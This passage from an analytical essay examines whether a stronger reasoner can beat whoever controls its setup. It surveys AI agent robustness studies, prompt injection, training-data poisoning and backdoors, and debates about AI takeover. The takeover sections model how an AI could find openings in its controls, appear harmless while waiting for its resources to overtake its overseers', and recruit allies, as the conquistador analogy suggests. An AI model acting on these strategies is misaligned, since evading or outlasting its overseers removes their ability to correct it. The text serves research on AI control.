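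Training an older model, GUI-Owl-7B, on tasks with pop-ups and similar interruptions raised its success rate on such tasks from 43.2% to 54.2%. Training on tasks that trapped it in a repeating cycle of screens raised its success rate only from 35.6% to 36.4%.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), eight of nine reasoning models kept to their correct answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. The study asked factual questions and challenged each correct answer eight times, for example by claiming that most people disagreed. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest accuracy before the challenges, at 94.9%, but averaged 86.3% during them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was effective against every model. GPT-4o was the only comparison, so the reasoning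 models' advantage may come partly from other improvements in newer models.

### More time to reason

Giving the same model more time to reason is a cleaner test because its training stays the same. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, usually resisted attacks better when they used more computation, though some attacks still worked just as well. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit against prompt injection in smaller open models.

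The second paper also found that extra reasoning reduced robustness if the attacker could see the model's intermediate steps. One likely reason is that each extra step is another chance to reveal something the model should keep secret, even if the final answer is safe.

### Random faults and deliberate deception

These studies partly disagree because they test different things. The faults in AgentPerturb and the phone experiments resemble ordinary accidents, which happen regardless of which mistakes the agent is likely to make. An opponent can look for a fault that causes one of those mistakes.

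Suppose a weak agent falls for one false document in 50 and a strong agent for one in 200. Against documents chosen at random, the strong agent is four times safer. Now suppose that an opponent can try documents on copies of both agents beforehand, and that each document is an independent trial. The chance of finding at least one that works is

| Documents tried | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
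| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Capability protects an agent well against an opponent with few attempts, but very little against one with many. A benchmark that uses random faults measures only how well the agent is protected against an opponent with few attempts.

None of these agent benchmarks uses an opponent who adapts to each agent. TRAP used the same attacks against every model, and AgentLSD used the same traps. Wang and colleagues came closer. They tuned their fault generator's instructions to do as much damage as possible to OpenAI's o3, then used the same generator against every model. Even so, o3 lost a smaller fraction of its τ²-bench score to faulty tools than any other model did. Tuning general instructions is a much weaker attack than searching for a particular mistake, as the adversary that beat KataGo did.

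The age of the models matters too. The strongest model in TRAP was GPT-5, while AgentPerturb included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The three most capable models in AgentPerturb lost less than half as much performance on average as the other seven. This is some reason to expect further improvement against accidental faults. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because nobody was trying to deceive those three models in particular.

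### Poisoned training data

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wasn't fooled by the fake citations because it noticed that papers it expected were missing and relied on what it already knew. An opponent who can alter the training data can corrupt that knowledge too. The opponent then controls the agent's starting position, and the agent may use a planted belief to judge everything it reads later.

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, or 100,000 documents in a collection of 100 million. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more data.

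In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute poisoned the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 would be 0.00025%.

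The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here a trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. Without it they behaved normally, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could easily miss the backdoor in ordinary tests.

The main experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach and does limited harm. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model give subtly bad advice or write insecure code, or that the number would stay the same for today's much larger models. Developers also filter their data and train models further after initial training, which may weaken a backdoor. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the result. It still undermines the idea that a large training set protects a model by diluting whatever an attacker adds.

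In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false claims in documents that had no trigger, and compared them with models trained on matching true claims. When asked directly, the models trained on false claims gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where decisions depended on the same fact, the false documents raised the share of choices that followed the false claim by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

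The false belief did more harm than that gap might suggest, because the models' accuracy in the game fell by more than those choices explain. After training on corrections, the models again answered the direct question correctly, but their decisions did not recover. A developer who checked for poisoning by asking the model what it believed could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

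## When the reasoner can act outside the setup

An opponent who plants false pages controls only part of what an agent reads, so the agent may still find an honest source. In the formal models, the setter's control is complete, meaning that the reasoner can take only the actions the model lists. A Nim player can't add counters to the table, and the judge in the persuasion example can't send out her own investigator. Control is incomplete when the reasoner can also do something that the setter didn't foresee or can't prevent.

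Bouton's proof holds against any opponent, however intelligent, who has to follow the rules of Nim, but it doesn't cover one who moves a counter when the other player isn't looking. Someone can therefore accept all the theorems and still believe that, outside a mathematical model, a good enough reasoner would defeat any setter.

### Four premises

That belief needs four premises:

1. Real setups contain options that their designers missed.
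2. Better reasoners find more of these options.
3. Finding one is enough to win.
4. The setter can't repair the setup in time.

There is good evidence that designers miss options. Crockfords hadn't told its croupier to refuse when a gambler asked her to turn the cards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had reached a real company's systems in July, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. A setter can have less control than it intended, and it may not know this beforehand.

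Better reasoners plausibly find more of these options when other things are equal, but often they aren't. The program that beat KataGo was a poor Go player, but it could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, and that access mattered more than its general skill. A much better reasoner with no copy and only one attempt might have found nothing.

The setter can look for the same openings and close them. Suppose a setup has *k* openings, the reasoner finds each one at an average rate *r*, and the setter finds and closes each one at an average rate *s*. If the searches are independent, the chance that the reasoner gets to at least one opening first is

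*1 − (s / (r + s))ᵏ*

| Openings | Setter finds them ten times as fast | Equally fast | Reasoner finds them ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 61% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The reasoner has to win only one of these races. With ten openings, it has a 61% chance of doing so even if the setter is ten times as fast. Removing nine of the openings before the start would cut that chance to 9%. To get the same result through faster repairs, the setter would have to be about a hundred times as fast as the reasoner.

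Several barriers in a row also help the setter. If the reasoner must get through three independent barriers with one opening each, and the setter is ten times as fast, the reasoner's chance falls below one in 1,000. With ten openings in each barrier, the chance is 23%.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, suggest that people could use AI tools to build far more software with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This would remove vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, so a verified program could still be exploited in ways the specification missed, just as the croupier who turned the cards was exploited while following her instructions.

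A reasoner who finds a way past the setter's controls may still not win. Ivey won £7.7 million at the table but never collected it. What a reasoner can do once past the controls depends on how far ahead it can plan and how much power it can gain, and people who write about advanced AI disagree about both.

### How far ahead a plan can reach

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so nobody can predict it far ahead. In Heninger's (2023) example of pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about five each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, and the prediction is useless.

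The number of bounces a player can predict is roughly

*log(size of a disk / starting uncertainty) / log 5*

For a disk 2.5 centimetres wide, someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely raises that to only about six, and more intelligence doesn't change the formula.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that similar limits apply to many things people care about. Weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages beyond about 10 days. A forecaster can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains in April, but in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.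 They acknowledge that nobody has settled how much chaos in single neurons affects what a person does.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story sometimes told about a highly intelligent AI system locked in a box. The system says something that makes its listener speak to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow. If people's reactions are even partly chaotic, the system couldn't follow the chain either.

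That is a good objection to the story, but a reasoner doesn't have to plan that way. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* answered that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that these limits would stop it from outsmarting people.

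Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time. A planner who can't intervene after starting it will succeed 12% of the time. If the planner can see when a step has failed and try it once more, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 82% of the time. Chaos therefore limits a reasoner who must decide everything in advance much more than one who can watch and correct. Shorter plans also help, since a three-step plan with no second tries works 73% of the time. An opponent who controls the setup therefore gains by keeping the reasoner's plans long and its feedback poor.

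Barak and Edelman use the same idea to compare people with AI systems. They argue that better information processing helps a great deal over short and medium horizons but less and less over longer ones, because even the best forecasts eventually become no better than a rule of thumb. They expect AI to be worth much more as an engineer than as a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. On average, doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast reasoning were the key to running a large organisation, its leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

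The same figures also suggest that reasoning has some value in top jobs. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the mean, so scores rise with the size of the firm. The data can't show what a much larger advantage in reasoning would do, because they cover only differences between people, who reach these jobs through many other qualities.

Barak and Edelman also point out that long horizons make training harder. If an agent learns only from the final result and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it will finish 37% of attempts at a 100-step task but only about one in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task. This part of the argument is much weaker now than it was in 2022, when reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models and agents that carry out long tasks,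 partly by rewarding intermediate steps that they can check.

Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that people wouldn't face an AI system with long-term goals unaided, because they would have AI tools of their own for short-term work such as writing and checking software. They argue that the system could win only if AI systems with long-term goals were far more useful than those tools in several important fields. With these tools, the setter's rate of finding openings would rise along with the reasoner's, provided the tools are good and setters use them in time.

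One commenter on the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. As the table of openings shows, the average return to planning can be small even when a few plans work extremely well. But the objection shows only that such a plan might exist, and a reasoner would still have to recognise it among many that look equally good.

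### Whether intelligence brings power

If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then the more intelligent player wins by definition. Patel (2026) notes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at predicting, planning and computing, how often it leads to power is an open question.

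The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power in a passage of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Roughly, a system's capability is what it can do, and its power is how far it can change its surroundings. A system might be able to run a power station perfectly but have no power over one, because nobody has connected it to the controls. In the same passage, they reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour unnecessary.

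In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They believe that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

A setter provides limits from outside the system, so the two researchers' argument in effect depends on setters keeping enough control. An AI system can't get a bank's permission to move money by reasoning alone, but people and software grant that permission, and a system that could deceive either might get it. The argument therefore works best where a reasoner can't easily influence whoever enforces the limit.

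Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that skilled forecasting teams, unlike chess players, already get nearly everything they can out of the available data. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human evolution never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that AI will improve the tools. Their prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so a system could be more persuasive than any expert on ordinary questions and still be unable to talk a guard into opening a door.

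Patel makes a related argument about people. Political leaders are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, not because they calculate better than everyone else. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in the usual commercial ways, and does not expect a single AI system to outthink everybody.

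A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum questions the comparison with individuals. Thousands of copies of one AI system could pursue the same goals, whereas Trevithick had to rely on investors and partners who had their own. Cooperating copies are more like a group than an individual, which matters if groups gain power through intelligence more reliably than individuals do. The copies would still need access to money, machines or people before their cooperation had much effect.

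### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks a small group can get that access surprisingly quickly. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he responds to the view that an AI system starting in a laboratory could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples are Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519, Francisco Pizarro, who set out to conquer the Inca Empire about a decade later, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

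None of the three had more resources than the states he attacked. Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic, with the conqueror persuading people to obey by winning battles and by looking like the ruler everyone else will end up obeying. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled after every victory would number 512,000 after ten victories. But it would have to win all ten battles, and with a 90% chance of winning each, it would do so only about a third of the time.

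One commenter on the talk compared this to an epidemic. Once a conqueror has enough of an advantage to keep winning, the final size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage was.

Historians attribute the victories to several causes besides the commanders' skill. The objections about disease are strongest for Mexico and Peru. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, after Cortés fled the city and before he returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the survivors had fought a civil war over the succession. Disease gave Afonso no comparable advantage, so Kokotajlo can reasonably say that a small force doesn't always need an epidemic to win. But Afonso mostly took ports, which he could attack and supply by sea, and left the interiors of the large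 Asian states alone.

Local allies matter even more to the argument about reasoning. Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native, and cites this as an example of how quickly conquerors can turn conquered people into extra soldiers. Another commenter, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues instead that Mexico's peoples were already hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest power among them. The city-state of Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and it kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. Its leaders were reasoning too, and for a time they may have used Cortés as much as he used them.

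Experts also disagree about how large the Spaniards' advantage in weapons was. Kokotajlo plays it down, noting that their early guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the soldiers swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth. The Spaniards came close to being wiped out several times. Some military historians consider the advantage very large, because steel and horses let small forces scatter much bigger ones that had never faced cavalry. Inca commanders later learned to trap horsemen in mountain passes, but by then the Spaniards held the Inca capital. This partly supports the premise that a setter may not repair the setup in time.

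Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa by inviting him to a meeting and seizing him there, which Atahualpa apparently hadn't guarded against. The capture looks most like a victory for reasoning, but Pizarro didn't have to invent the trick, since Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler captive about ten years earlier. Kokotajlo himself attributes much of the conquistadors' cunning to their experience with many unfamiliar peoples, whereas the Incas had never met Europeans. That experience gave the conquistadors information, and a less capable commander with the same information might have done as well.

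Kokotajlo's choice of cases also limits what they can show. He started with two famous successes, predicted there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. A search for successful conquerors doesn't reveal how many others failed. When someone asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same.

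The cases refute the claim that a newcomer must begin with more strength than everyone else combined. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because nobody can rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan with the same ships, horses, allies and diseases but a commander who reasoned less well. They suggest watching both how well an AI system plans and whether it can recruit people.

### What handicap chess leaves out

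Leela's wins without a rook and titotal's wins against a queenless Stockfish are much better measured than anything about the conquistadors. But a chess player can't form alliances, hide, wait for a better moment or refuse to play, so chess understates what better reasoning can do in a real conflict. It also overstates it, because whoever set up the position can't add pieces once the game has begun.

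Chess players can't gain soldiers from the other side, which was Cortés's main method. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, comes closer, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. An extra piece at the start is therefore a less secure advantage, since the opponent can capture and use it. titotal's plan of trading pieces at every chance works in chess because captured pieces are gone for good, but in shogi it would give the opponent new attackers.

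A chess engine that starts without its queen also has to play on the setter's terms from the first move. A reasoner outside a game could wait and look harmless until the odds improved. Suppose it has a tenth of the setter's resources, and its resources grow by 20% a year while the setter's grow by 5%. It would catch up in about 17 years if the setter didn't notice. If both grew at the same rate, waiting wouldn't improve the reasoner's odds. If the setter noticed early, it could act while it still had about ten times the reasoner's resources.

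In other ways, chess favours the reasoner. Every piece is in view, the rules never change, and a program can practise from the same starting position millions of times. Barak and Edelman attribute AlphaZero's success partly to the small number of legal moves and the ability to return to an earlier position. Patel adds that designers built games such as Go to reward strategic reasoning, so, unsurprisingly, the better reasoner usually wins them.

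A setter outside the game can also bring in reinforcements, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did when they refloated Blue's ships. Leela usually recovers from a handicap by winning material a little at a time until the handicap is gone. Against an opponent who could replace a lost knight every ten moves, it would have to win pieces faster than the opponent replaced them. A break-even rating in chess applies to a fixed disadvantage, but outside chess the disadvantage can change during the contest.
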